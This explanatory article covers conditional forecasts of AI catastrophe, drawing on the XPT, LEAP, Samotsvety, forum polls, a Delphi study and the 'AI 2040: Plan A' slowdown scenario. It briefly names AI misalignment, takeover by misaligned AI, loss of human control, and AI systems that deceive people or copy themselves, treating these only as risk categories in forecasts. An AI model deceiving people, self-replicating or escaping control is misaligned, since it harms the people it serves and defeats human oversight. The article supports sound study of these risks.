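# Conditional forecasts of AI catastrophe that hold timelines or policy fixed

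## What does it mean to hold timelines or policy fixed?

A conditional forecast of AI catastrophe is an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is under a stated assumption. For example, a forecaster might estimate how likely AI is to cause human extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly all the cognitive work people do, arrives by a given year. Other forecasts assume that governments and companies adopt new safeguards, or that they add none. Since 2022, researchers have asked AI specialists and experienced general forecasters for such estimates, mostly in surveys and forecasting tournaments.

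The better-known figure, which people in the field call p(doom), makes no such assumption. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains it as a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe or doomsday scenario. Harford's *The problem with P(doom)* (2026) describes the term as suddenly mainstream and cites Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%.

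Conditional forecasts are an attempt to separate the reasons an estimate might change. Suppose a forecaster put the chance of AI catastrophe at 5.8% last year and puts it at 7.9% now. The two numbers don't show why the estimate rose. The forecaster may now expect AGI sooner, expect governments to do less about it, or think that alignment, the technical work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, is harder than it looked. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) likewise says that estimates depend heavily on what people assume about the course of AI development, the response of institutions and the difficulty of alignment. In practice, the reasons tend to arrive together. The essay *Have we already lost* (2026), for example, lists two separate grounds for pessimism: many AI companies have loose safety policies, and evidence suggests that progress is following the faster timelines.

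### Conditional probability and the law of total probability

Write U for the outcome, such as extinction caused by AI by 2100, and c for the condition. The conditional probability of U given c is

P(U|c) = P(U and c) / P(c)

for any c with a probability above zero. In words: set aside every future in which c fails, and find what share of the remaining probability belongs to futures in which U happens. P(U), with nothing assumed, is the unconditional forecast.

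The law of total probability connects the two. Since c either happens or does not,

P(U) = P(U|c) × P(c) + P(U|not c) × P(not c)

The unconditional forecast is an average of two conditional forecasts, weighted by the probability of each case, so it must lie between them.

For the forecaster whose figure rose, let c be the arrival of AGI by 2035. Suppose the forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% if AGI arrives by then and 3% if it does not. Last year the forecaster gave early arrival a 40% chance, so the overall risk was 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 3% = 5.8%. This year the forecaster gives it a 70% chance, so the overall risk is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 3% = 7.9%. The overall risk has risen by more than a third, even though the forecaster thinks AGI is as dangerous as before, whether it comes early or late.

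A second forecaster could report the same two totals for a different reason. This forecaster leaves the chance of early AGI at 40% and the risk without it at 3%, but raises the risk given early AGI from 10% to 15.25%. The total, (0.1525 × 0.40) + (0.03 × 0.60), is also 7.9%. Only the conditional figures from both years would show that the first forecaster changed their mind about when AGI will arrive and the second about how dangerous early AGI would be.

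The same formula can help one person work out what they think. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* gives the example of an expert who first puts U at about 10% without much thought. The expert then estimates how likely some related event is, and how likely U would be with and without it. Combining those three estimates gives 13%. According to the essay, the difference shows that thinking about the related event has clarified the expert's view of U.

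Fixing one variable leaves the others free to vary, so the 10% risk given early AGI is an average. For example, the forecaster might think that, if AGI arrives by 2035, there is a 25% chance that governments will have imposed strong safeguards, and put the risk at 4% with them and 12% without. The average is then 0.25 × 4% + 0.75 × 12% = 10%. If the forecaster later becomes certain that there will be no such safeguards, the conditional risk rises to 12%, even though the date is still fixed and the technical problem is no harder.

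Conditions based on dates are similarly loose. "AGI by 2070" covers arrival in 2030 and arrival in 2069, so a forecaster whose best guess moves from 2060 to 2035 may raise their estimate of the risk under that condition only because they now expect AGI sooner. A condition with a narrow window of years would hold timelines more nearly fixed, but fewer people would expect AGI to arrive in that window.

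### Who asks and who answers

Many of these questions come from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock. Its *About FRI* page lists conditional policy forecasts among its main lines of work, as a way to find the most promising policies on global problems such as nuclear risk.

FRI ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. The 169 participants, a mix of subject specialists and superforecasters, estimated threats to humanity and debated their estimates in teams. Because forecasts for distant years such as 2100 can't be scored soon enough, the organisers also rewarded participants for accurately predicting one another's answers. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run, and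 that neither group materially changed the other's views over four months of discussion.

Superforecasters are generalists with a record of accurate forecasts. Under the definition in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), most of them finished a year in the top 2% for accuracy in a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, and the rest did very well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. Their record comes mainly from short-range questions about politics and economics. Rose Hadshar cautions, in a summary of the XPT's findings on AI written jointly with FRI, that there is limited evidence that this record extends to technical subjects like AI or to forecasts over many decades.

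Domain experts know the subject professionally, but studies differ in whom they count as experts, and the experts' forecasts differ too. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts for FRI, and 13 of them put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 above 10%. The median forecast among experts in the XPT was 3%. McCaslin and colleagues recruited through their own and their funders' networks and did not expect a representative sample.

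The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has surveyed experts, superforecasters and members of the public since June 2025, returning to the same people so that changes in their views can be tracked. Its first report counted 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the ratings of 264 experts and superforecasters who judged AI's likely impact by 2040 in both the first survey and the eighth, about nine months later. The scale ranks technologies by their effect on society, with electricity at level 8 and the rise of humans at level 10. The experts' average expectation rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These are changes in expected impact, not in the expected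 date of AGI, but a similar shift could raise someone's p(doom) even if their opinion of how hard AI is to make safe stayed the same.

### Three kinds of condition

Some conditions set a date or a pace of progress. The XPT had no conditional questions about extinction from AI, but FRI asked participants several in a later survey. In one, participants assumed that "artificial general intelligence (AGI) has arisen by 2070" and gave the probability of human extinction by 2100 and by 2200. In that survey, AGI meant cheap AI systems that could fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation of the world by AI. LEAP's ninth survey, in May and June 2026, specified the pace of progress instead. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that respondents estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe under two scenarios for AI progress by 2030: slow progress,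 where AI is merely a capable assistant to human workers, and rapid progress, where AI can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

Other conditions suppose that people adopt a policy. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 AI experts, run in late 2025. In a Delphi study, panel members answer anonymously over several rounds and may revise their answers after seeing each other's reasons. For each AI risk in their field, the experts spread their probability over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the next five years. In one version they had to assume that organisations and governments "make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address risks from AI". This version in effect asked for the probability of catastrophic harm from each risk by 2030, given such efforts.

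Saeri and colleagues kept the wording short because they feared that a more specific figure, such as a share of GDP, would anchor the answers. They concede that experts may have imagined different policy packages, which makes this a rather weak way of holding policy fixed.

Forecasters can ask a question of the same form about a slowdown, which is a deliberate and usually international reduction in the pace of frontier AI development. An invented example is "If the United States and China agree by 2028 to limit the size of new AI training runs, what is the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100?" A careful respondent would still want to know whether both countries keep to the agreement, and for how long.

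The remaining kind supposes that a policy is absent. The experts in the Delphi study also answered for a "business as usual" world, in which organisations and governments continue their existing practices but "do not implement additional AI-specific risk mitigations". These answers differ from unconditional forecasts because most people expect at least some new measures. In LEAP's ninth survey, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. An unconditional forecast includes that expectation, and the business-as-usual condition removes it. If the forecaster thinks new safeguards would help, the business-as-usual figure should be higher than P(U).

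A respondent can read any of these conditions as news that something has happened, or as an intervention in which someone makes it happen and leaves the rest of the world as it was. For example, a forecaster who learns that rival governments have signed a slowdown treaty may suspect that something, such as an accident, frightened them into it, and may raise the risk estimate for that reason. If the forecaster instead imagines adding the same treaty to the present world, there is no reason to infer an accident, and the forecaster would more likely lower the estimate.

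Most questions do not specify which reading is meant. "Assume that AGI has arisen" fits both. In the study by McCaslin and colleagues, interviewees named events that would change their estimate of extinction risk and said by how much. The researchers note that the link between event and outcome could be causal but did not have to be, and that they did not ask which it was. An answer that treats the treaty as news may be sound but still be a poor guide to what the treaty would achieve.

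### Extinction, existential catastrophe and mass death

Holding timelines or policy fixed doesn't help if the definition of the outcome changes too, as it often does in public debate. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), "doom" is a catch-all for several paths to catastrophe. The article sets Elon Musk's estimate of as much as 20% beside the 25% chance that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives to things going "really, really badly", which need not mean that anyone dies. "X-risk", short for existential risk, is also ambiguous. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers uses it to mean only extinction by AI, and says so explicitly.

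Extinction is the narrowest of the three outcomes. The XPT defined it as a fall in the human population below 5,000. Existential catastrophe is broader. The philosopher Toby Ord defines it as "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential", which includes extinction but also, for example, a permanent tyranny under which billions go on living. The XPT and LEAP's ninth survey defined mass death as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and FRI calls an event of that size a catastrophe. Humanity might recover from losing a tenth of its people, in which case the event would not be an existential catastrophe, whereas the permanent tyranny would be an existential catastrophe without mass death.

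Forecasts depend heavily on which outcome is being forecast. The median superforecaster in the XPT gave AI a 2.13% chance of causing mass death by 2100 and a 0.38% chance of causing extinction. The median domain expert gave 12% and 3%. Someone who answered the extinction question one year and the mass-death question the next could seem to have become several times as worried without changing any beliefs.

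Forecasts define "catastrophe" differently, so the definition needs checking each time. Saeri and colleagues count more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial damage as a catastrophe, while the XPT required about 800 million deaths. Their experts gave most of the 24 AI risks a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years under business as usual. The XPT's median forecasts for an AI catastrophe by 2030 were 0.01% among superforecasters and 0.35% among experts. Saeri and colleagues cite their more lenient definition in explaining why the XPT's figures are lower.

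## How high do forecasters put the risk if AGI comes by a given date, or if progress is fast?

The latest figures come from LEAP's ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. Catastrophe here again means the death of over a tenth of humanity within five years. In surveys and polls from 2022 and 2023, respondents instead estimated the risk if AGI arrived by a given date. The medians ranged from 1% to 87%, largely because the questions and respondents differed.

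### What "slow" and "rapid" mean

Murphy and colleagues give the full text of the scenarios as LEAP first used them in 2025. Each scenario describes what AI can do by the end of 2030.

Under slow progress, AI can handle roughly half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. It can review the research on almost any topic as well as a capable PhD student, but it rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems. Some household robots can load a dishwasher, though more slowly than most people and with occasional help.

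In the rapid-progress scenario, no freelance software engineer can outperform AI. Autonomous AI researchers finish in days, weeks or months what used to take years, and a single AI agent can write a prize-winning novel, turn it into a film and negotiate the contracts for both. Robots can do housework in any home in the world, faster and more reliably than most people. In the moderate scenario, AI is an effective collaborator that can take on almost any freelance software job of up to five days.

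A capability counts only if AI can do the task about as reliably as a human professional, with computing costs no higher than the professional's pay for the same hours. The scenarios fix only what AI can do and leave policy open. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) used the same three scenarios in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* and reminded respondents that regulation, social norms or practical difficulties could delay the use of such systems. Forecasters who assume rapid progress can therefore still disagree about whether governments will keep AI away from weapons and power grids.

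AI still improves in the slow-progress scenario. One critic of the question objected that even its lowest option assumed a great deal of progress, while some panel members thought AI had already got that far. By the time of the ninth survey, AI was no longer far from that level in software. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that in May 2026 the testing organisation METR found that Anthropic's Mythos model could complete tasks that take a human expert about three hours, with an 80% success rate. Someone answering a few weeks later under the slow scenario was therefore close to assuming that AI would get only a little better at programming by 2030.

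### What the LEAP experts answered

Under slow progress, the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. Under rapid progress, the figures were 1%, 5% and 10%. The Forecasting Research Institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase, which matches the figures for 2050 and 2100. The increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold, but it is harder to interpret because the condition and the outcome have the same deadline. If AI reaches the level in the rapid scenario only in late 2030, it would have hardly any time to kill a tenth of humanity by the end of the year, so a catastrophe by then would mostly have to come from earlier, less advanced systems.

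In the median answers for both scenarios, about half of the century's risk falls before 2050. The experts seem to expect the danger to continue for decades, rather than end soon after very capable AI arrives.

In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would grow large enough to kill a tenth of the world's population. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first. Other answers in the survey suggest that smaller disasters are likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, and, if one happens, a 50% chance that it happens by 2035. The optimists' argument also depends on governments acting on the warning in time, which rapid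 progress would make harder.

The institute also asked survey respondents about catastrophes of the same size from any cause, including war and disease. Under rapid progress, the median expert put that risk at 15% by 2100. The institute then calculated AI's share of this risk for each respondent. The median share was about two-thirds under rapid progress and about 30% under slow progress.

Judging by these shares, the experts seem to think that the speed of AI progress changes the risk from AI a great deal and the risk from other causes very little. Under rapid progress, they put the total risk at 15% and the risk from AI at 10%, which leaves 5 percentage points for other causes. Under slow progress, they put the risk from AI at 2% and its share of the total at 30%, which implies a total of about 7% and again leaves about 5 points. This calculation is rough because it combines medians that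 may come from different people.

Respondents who attributed a large share of the risk to AI argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Those who attributed a small share considered the main non-AI dangers substantial on their own. Part of this disagreement is about which deaths count as AI-related. If an army uses AI to plan its strikes and a nuclear war follows, one expert may count those deaths and another may not.

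The speed of progress matters much less for some other harms. The median expert expected Americans to report $46 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2031 under slow progress and $70 billion under rapid progress, about 50% more. The expected benefits also rise with speed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, on the survey that followed, describes forecasts of a ten-year increase in life expectancy and over a million fewer deaths from disease. The higher risk under rapid progress therefore doesn't by itself show that slow progress would be better overall.

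The panel considered moderate progress more likely than either slow or rapid progress. In the first survey, the average expert predicted that 28% of the panel would say in 2030 that progress was slow and 23% would say it was rapid, which leaves about half for moderate. The institute's published highlights from the ninth survey don't include a catastrophe forecast for moderate progress, so readers can't average the results into an unconditional forecast.

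Rapid progress by 2030 would also come well before the panel expects AGI. In its eighth survey, which closed eight days before the ninth opened, the Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median forecast was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039.

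### The survey after the XPT

The XPT participants answered their conditional questions in a survey after the tournament, which had closed to new forecasts on 31 October 2022. Only some of them took part, so FRI compared their answers with the same people's tournament forecasts. In the tournament, the median superforecaster in this group had put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%, and the median AI expert at 2%. Assuming AGI by 2070, the medians for human extinction by 2100 were 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts. The superforecasters' median more than quadrupled and the experts' tripled, though it isn't obvious that the conditional and unconditional medians are consistent with each other in either group.

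Again assuming AGI by 2070, the median superforecaster put the risk of extinction by 2200 at 3%, and the median expert put it at 7%. The groups also differ about timing. Going by the medians, superforecasters place two-thirds of the risk after 2100, at least 30 years after AGI arrives, while experts place almost all of it before 2100.

FRI also asked about transformative AI, which it defined as at least one year in which world output is more than 15% above its previous annual peak. Assuming this happens by 2070, superforecasters put the risk at 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200, the same as for AGI. Experts put it at 3% and 5%, lower than for AGI. They may have taken such growth as a sign that people had AI under control. But only 23 experts answered, so a few different answers could have moved the median.

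The before-and-after comparison is imprecise because the two questions covered different outcomes. The tournament question was about extinction caused by AI and defined extinction by a population threshold. The later question was "What is the probability of human extinction", without specifying a cause or defining extinction, so someone who read it literally would have included nuclear war, engineered pandemics and asteroids.

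That reading would make a large difference. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, one of the researchers behind the tournament, says that superforecasters in it put the risk of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 1%, and experts put it at 6%. When the later survey asked respondents to assume AGI by 2070, the medians were the same. So the answers, taken literally, could mean that the arrival of AGI doesn't change the chance of extinction.

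Most respondents probably didn't mean this, since they were answering a question about AGI after months of debate about AI risk, and many must have had AI in mind as the cause. But the wording doesn't show how many included other causes, so "quadrupled" and "tripled" are best treated as rough upper estimates of the change in AI risk. The 6% in the interview also covers experts in every field, including nuclear weapons and biology, while the later survey's figure comes from AI experts alone.

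### Samotsvety and the forum polls

The often-quoted 38% comes from a post of 9 September 2022 by Samotsvety (2022), a small group of forecasters with strong records on public forecasting sites. The FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange, had asked the group for the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI if AGI is developed by 2070. Its definition of AGI was almost the same as the one FRI used after the XPT. Eleven members answered, and their forecasts ranged from 4% to 98%.

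The group's method for combining such scattered answers affects the result. Eli Lifland, one of its founders, dropped the highest and lowest forecasts and took the geometric mean of the odds of the rest. A probability p has odds of p/(1 − p), so 80% has odds of 4. For n forecasts, the combined odds are

O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

and the combined probability is O/(1 + O). Suppose the forecasts left after trimming are 10%, 30% and 80%. Their odds are 0.11, 0.43 and 4, the geometric mean is about 0.58, and the combined forecast is about 37%. The median of the same three forecasts is 30% and the ordinary average is 40%. Samotsvety's 38% is therefore not a median like the LEAP and XPT figures.

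Lifland worried that the group was skewed towards effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and in which concern about AI is common. He therefore calculated a separate figure, 23%, for the five members who had not been highly engaged in the movement before joining the group. The group published no reasons for its forecasts, so readers can't tell what explains the gap.

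In the same post, the group put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, assuming that no other catastrophe prevents advanced AI first. Unlike the 38%, this figure doesn't assume that AGI arrives. The group gave transformative AI an 81% chance of arriving by 2100, so its risk of takeover given transformative AI was about 25/81, or 31%. On that basis, takeover makes up about four-fifths of the risk from AI. One summary put the share at two-thirds because it compared the 25% directly with the 38%, and its author accepted the correction.

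Lifland also started *Forecasting thread*, a poll on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two sites where people discuss AI risk. By October 2022, anyone could enter a probability of existential catastrophe from AI for each of five periods in which AGI might arrive. Lifland knew of no earlier survey that had asked how the risk depends on when AGI arrives.

For AGI between 2025 and 2030, the 42 entries had a median of about 75% but ranged from 3% to 99%. Seven were below 20% and thirteen were 90% or higher. At least one person voted twice by accident, and the respondents were self-selected, mostly readers with a strong interest in the subject.

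The median risk was lower for later AGI dates, falling from 87% for AGI before 2025 to about 75% for 2025 to 2030, 65% for the 2030s, 46% for 2040 to 2060 and 34% for later dates. Nearly everyone who answered for both 2025 to 2030 and after 2060 gave the later period a lower risk, whether their estimate for the earlier period was near 10% or near 90%. Two people gave the later period a higher risk, one of them going from 18% to 45%.

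Lifland's own entries show how someone might arrive at a smaller effect. He put the risk at 65%, 60%, 55%, 50% and 45% if AGI arrives in the first through fifth periods, and the chance of it arriving in each at 1%, 8%, 28%, 25% and 38%. Weighting the risks by those chances gives 50.45%, close to his overall estimate of about 50%.

He divided the futures that turn out well into three groups. In the first, alignment is fairly easy, and extra years make little difference. In the second, hard technical work solves it, and a later date helps by giving the research field time to grow. In the third, the technical work also depends on governments and companies slowing down. He was unsure whether a later date would help in this group, because delay might allow time for warnings but might also put less cautious developers in the lead. He concluded that timelines matter "a fair bit but not an overwhelming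 amount".

In a smaller LessWrong poll from early 2023, the median respondent gave a 41% chance of an extinction-level catastrophe if AGI is developed at any time before 2100 and 50% if it is developed on 1 January 2030. The median fell to 28% for an AGI built on the same day solely to answer questions. So these respondents thought the kind of system mattered more than whether it came in 2030 or at some unspecified time this century. Only 26 people had answered the question about AGI before 2100 when the poll's author added up the results. About half of the poll's predictions were below 10% or above 90%, and the form didn't accept anything under 1%.

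### The results compared

The table gives medians except for Samotsvety's combined forecast. The entries for the forum thread are medians of the individual votes.

| Condition | Outcome | Respondents | Date | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress by 2030 | AI-related death of over 10% of people within five years, by 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | LEAP experts | May–June 2026 | 0.08% / 1% / 2% |
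| Rapid AI progress by 2030 | Same | LEAP experts | May–June 2026 | 1% / 5% / 10% |
| AGI by 2070 | Human extinction, no cause named, by 2100 / 2200 | 78 XPT superforecasters | After October 2022 | 1% / 3% |
| AGI by 2070 | Same | 23 XPT AI experts | After October 2022 | 6% / 7% |
| Transformative AI by 2070 | Same | 78 XPT superforecasters | After October 2022 | 1% / 3% |
| Transformative AI by 2070 | Same | 23 XPT AI experts | After October 2022 | 3% / 5% |
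| AGI by 2070 | Existential catastrophe from AI, no end date | 11 Samotsvety forecasters | September 2022 | 38% |
| AGI before 2025 | Existential catastrophe from AI, no end date | Forum thread, 40 entries | From 2022 | 87% |
| AGI 2025–2030 | Same | Forum thread, 42 entries | From 2022 | 75% |
| AGI 2030–2040 | Same | Forum thread, 43 entries | From 2022 | 65% |
| AGI 2040–2060 | Same | Forum thread, 41 entries | From 2022 | 46% |
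| AGI after 2060 | Same | Forum thread, 42 entries | From 2022 | 34% |
| AGI before 2100 | Extinction-level catastrophe, no end date | LessWrong poll, 26 people | Early 2023 | 41% |
| AGI on 1 January 2030 | Same | LessWrong poll, number not given | Early 2023 | 50% |

FRI has also asked experts about machines reaching parity with humans, as one question in a conditional tree, a branching diagram of possible events.

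Respondents compared an earlier or faster arrival with a later or slower one only in LEAP and the two forum polls, and in each the typical answer was that earlier or faster is more dangerous. The XPT risk figures also rise when AGI is assumed to arrive by 2070, but they don't show whether earlier arrival is more dangerous, because the forecast they are compared with allows for AGI never arriving. Suppose a forecaster thinks that only AGI could cause extinction, gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2070, and ignores any later arrival. Assuming that AGI arrives by 2070 then doubles their estimate of the risk, even if they think the date makes no difference.

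The LEAP comparison could have the same problem, since slow progress up to 2030 makes it less likely that very capable AI arrives this century, but this probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Suppose a forecaster holds both median views, 2% under slow progress and 10% under rapid progress. Even if slow progress cut the chance of AGI this century to 50%, an overall risk of 2% would imply a risk of at most 4% if AGI does arrive. That is still well below 10%, so the forecaster must think that a later arrival is safer, or that the AI that arrives later will be less powerful.

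Samotsvety put the risk at 38% and the median XPT superforecaster put it at 1%, though both groups assumed AGI by 2070 under nearly the same definition and made their forecasts within months of each other. Part of the gap comes from the outcomes they forecast. The superforecasters were estimating the chance of extinction by 2200, while Samotsvety set no end date and forecast existential catastrophe, which includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose control. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because even the lowest forecast from a Samotsvety member was 4%, and several members are superforecasters themselves.

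The choice of respondents probably affects the forecasts a good deal. In the XPT, 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The forum polls reached people who spent their free time reading about AI risk. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists this kind of selection bias among the known weaknesses of expert surveys. It also lists framing and anchoring, which is the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. FRI found an extreme case of both when it asked the general public for the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when people answered with a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and were given examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning.

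Conditions that sound alike can describe very different worlds. The experts surveyed by Karger and colleagues forecast US economic growth of around 4% a year under the rapid scenario, whereas the XPT survey's definition of transformative AI required the world economy to grow by more than 15% in a year. A forecaster could easily think one of these worlds dangerous and the other unlikely to happen.

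Changes between conditions are somewhat easier to compare than levels if they are measured in odds, because a forecast of 75% can't rise fivefold but its odds can. The odds implied by LEAP's median forecasts for 2100 are 5.4 times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. The odds implied by the forum thread's medians are five to six times as high for AGI in 2025 to 2030 as for AGI after 2060, although its respondents were far more worried to begin with. The similarity may be a coincidence, since the two pairs of conditions are so different and Lifland's own odds less than doubled between the thread's two periods. But it suggests that people who disagree greatly about how dangerous AI is can still broadly agree about how much an early arrival would raise the odds.

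## How high do they put it given a slowdown, new safeguards or no new rules?

The 272 experts in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues expected practical safeguards to roughly halve the chance of catastrophe from the most dangerous AI risks. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote a plan for a US–China slowdown, personally estimates a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt something like it.

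The Delphi conditions reverse LEAP's approach. They fix what governments and companies do for five years, and each expert had to judge how fast AI would improve in that time.

### The Delphi panel's answers

The study ran in three rounds. In September 2025, the experts gave their first ratings and could add reasons. In October, they saw the spread of everyone's ratings and the anonymous reasons, and could revise their own ratings. They did the same in November. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk.

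The study defined catastrophe broadly. Besides the thresholds of 1 million deaths and $100 billion in damage, it included civilisational-scale harm that need not kill anyone. The study's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, gives the collapse of democratic norms or of privacy as examples. The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot because some AI risks were already causing more damage than that.

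Under business as usual, with no new AI-specific safeguards, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Under "pragmatic mitigations", five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation.

The table gives the experts' average probability of catastrophe for five of the risks.

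| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems that can, for example, deceive people, design weapons or copy themselves, whether the harm comes from misuse, misalignment or accident. "Competitive dynamics" covers races between companies or states that lead them to release unsafe systems.

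The fall from 18 risks to five makes the safeguards look more effective than the changes in probability do. Saeri and colleagues chose 10% as a convenient reference level, so a risk drops off the list even if its probability only falls from 10.5% to 9.5%. With the safeguards, all 24 risks still had at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe.

The risks that looked worst under business as usual also fell by the most percentage points. The experts may think these risks are easier to reduce, or that work on them has already begun. But a risk that starts at 21% can fall further than one that starts at 11%, and the researchers say their design can't separate these explanations.

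Starting levels don't fully explain how far the estimates fell. Those for competitive dynamics and power centralisation started at similar levels, but the first fell by more than half and the second by about two-fifths. One expert's comment suggests this may be because the companies that build AI are often best placed to capture its benefits, and technical safeguards do little to change that. The estimates are imprecise, however, with a 95% confidence interval of 12% to 25% for power centralisation under business as usual.

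The study doesn't give an overall probability of an AI catastrophe under either condition, and readers can't calculate one from the 24 answers because the risk categories overlap. For example, an attack with a bioweapon that AI helped to design could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. But if the categories all covered the same few events, the overall chance could be little higher than the 21.5% for the largest single risk.

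The averages are also means, whereas the LEAP and XPT figures are medians. A few very high answers can pull a mean well above the median. If nine experts say 5% and one says 60%, the mean is 10.5% and the median is 5%. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts disagreed most sharply about the probability of catastrophe, so the gap between mean and median could be large.

They also warn that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risks may worry about them more than other experts do, and that specialists may be especially worried about the risks in their own field. Both problems probably raise the figures under both conditions, but they distort the comparison less because the same people answered for both.

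### How close is "business as usual" to no regulation?

Under "business as usual", existing practices continue, and by September 2025 these included some binding rules on AI. The European Union's AI Act, for example, had begun to impose duties on developers of general-purpose models in August. An expert who followed the wording would have assumed that those duties continued, although the phrase sounds like it describes a world without binding rules.

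The business-as-usual condition is also stricter in one respect than an absence of regulation, because it assumes that companies add no new voluntary safeguards for five years, even as their models improve. With no binding rules, companies could still choose to test their models more carefully, restrict access to dangerous ones or spend more on security.

It isn't clear that every expert read it this way. AI companies already tend to add safeguards when they release more capable models, so an expert could reasonably count that as an existing practice. Others may have imagined the models of 2030 with only the safeguards of 2025, which would be much more dangerous.

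The risk without binding regulation could therefore be higher or lower than the business-as-usual figures. Repealing existing law would presumably raise the risk, and allowing new voluntary measures would lower it. A forecaster might give a lower figure for no regulation than for business as usual if they think companies will protect the public voluntarily, or a higher one if they think competition will prevent that.

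The pragmatic condition leaves the choice of measures open but doesn't require a slowdown, and an expert who thought only a slowdown would help couldn't express that view in these probabilities.

### The slowdown in "AI 2040: Plan A"

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, published a detailed slowdown scenario called *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. Its six authors include Eli Lifland, who started the forum poll on AGI dates. The group was already known for a 2025 report that predicted dire outcomes from AI, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

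In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). They pause frontier development in 2035, when AI matches top human experts, and resume in 2040. Inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and companies publish their research on frontier models. If the deal collapses, both countries destroy the computing power built since it began, so that neither can use it to race faster than before.

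The authors call Plan A a recommendation, not a prediction. They put the chance of Plan A or something like it happening at 5% to 20%, according to 80,000 Hours' July 2026 interview with Kokotajlo, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Even if it does happen, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%. Without a slowdown, he thinks people would more likely than not lose control of AI.

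Kokotajlo expects that people won't solve alignment in time, largely because he doesn't expect them to have long enough. He thinks a few months would not be enough, and that human researchers working alone probably couldn't do it in a decade. He is more hopeful if, during that decade, people build trustworthy AI researchers that are as capable as humans but much faster. He says alignment is probably solvable if governments carry out Plan A really well.

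The 15% shows that much of Kokotajlo's pessimism is about politics and speed. From an overall estimate alone, a reader might conclude that he considers alignment close to hopeless.

An unlikely policy has little effect on an overall forecast. Suppose someone puts the risk at 15% with Plan A and 60% without it, where the 60% is invented for this example. If Plan A has a 5% chance of happening, the overall risk is 0.05 × 15% + 0.95 × 60%, or about 58%. If it has a 20% chance, the overall risk is 51%. Making Plan A four times as likely lowers the forecast by only about 7 percentage points, although Plan A itself would cut the risk by three-quarters.

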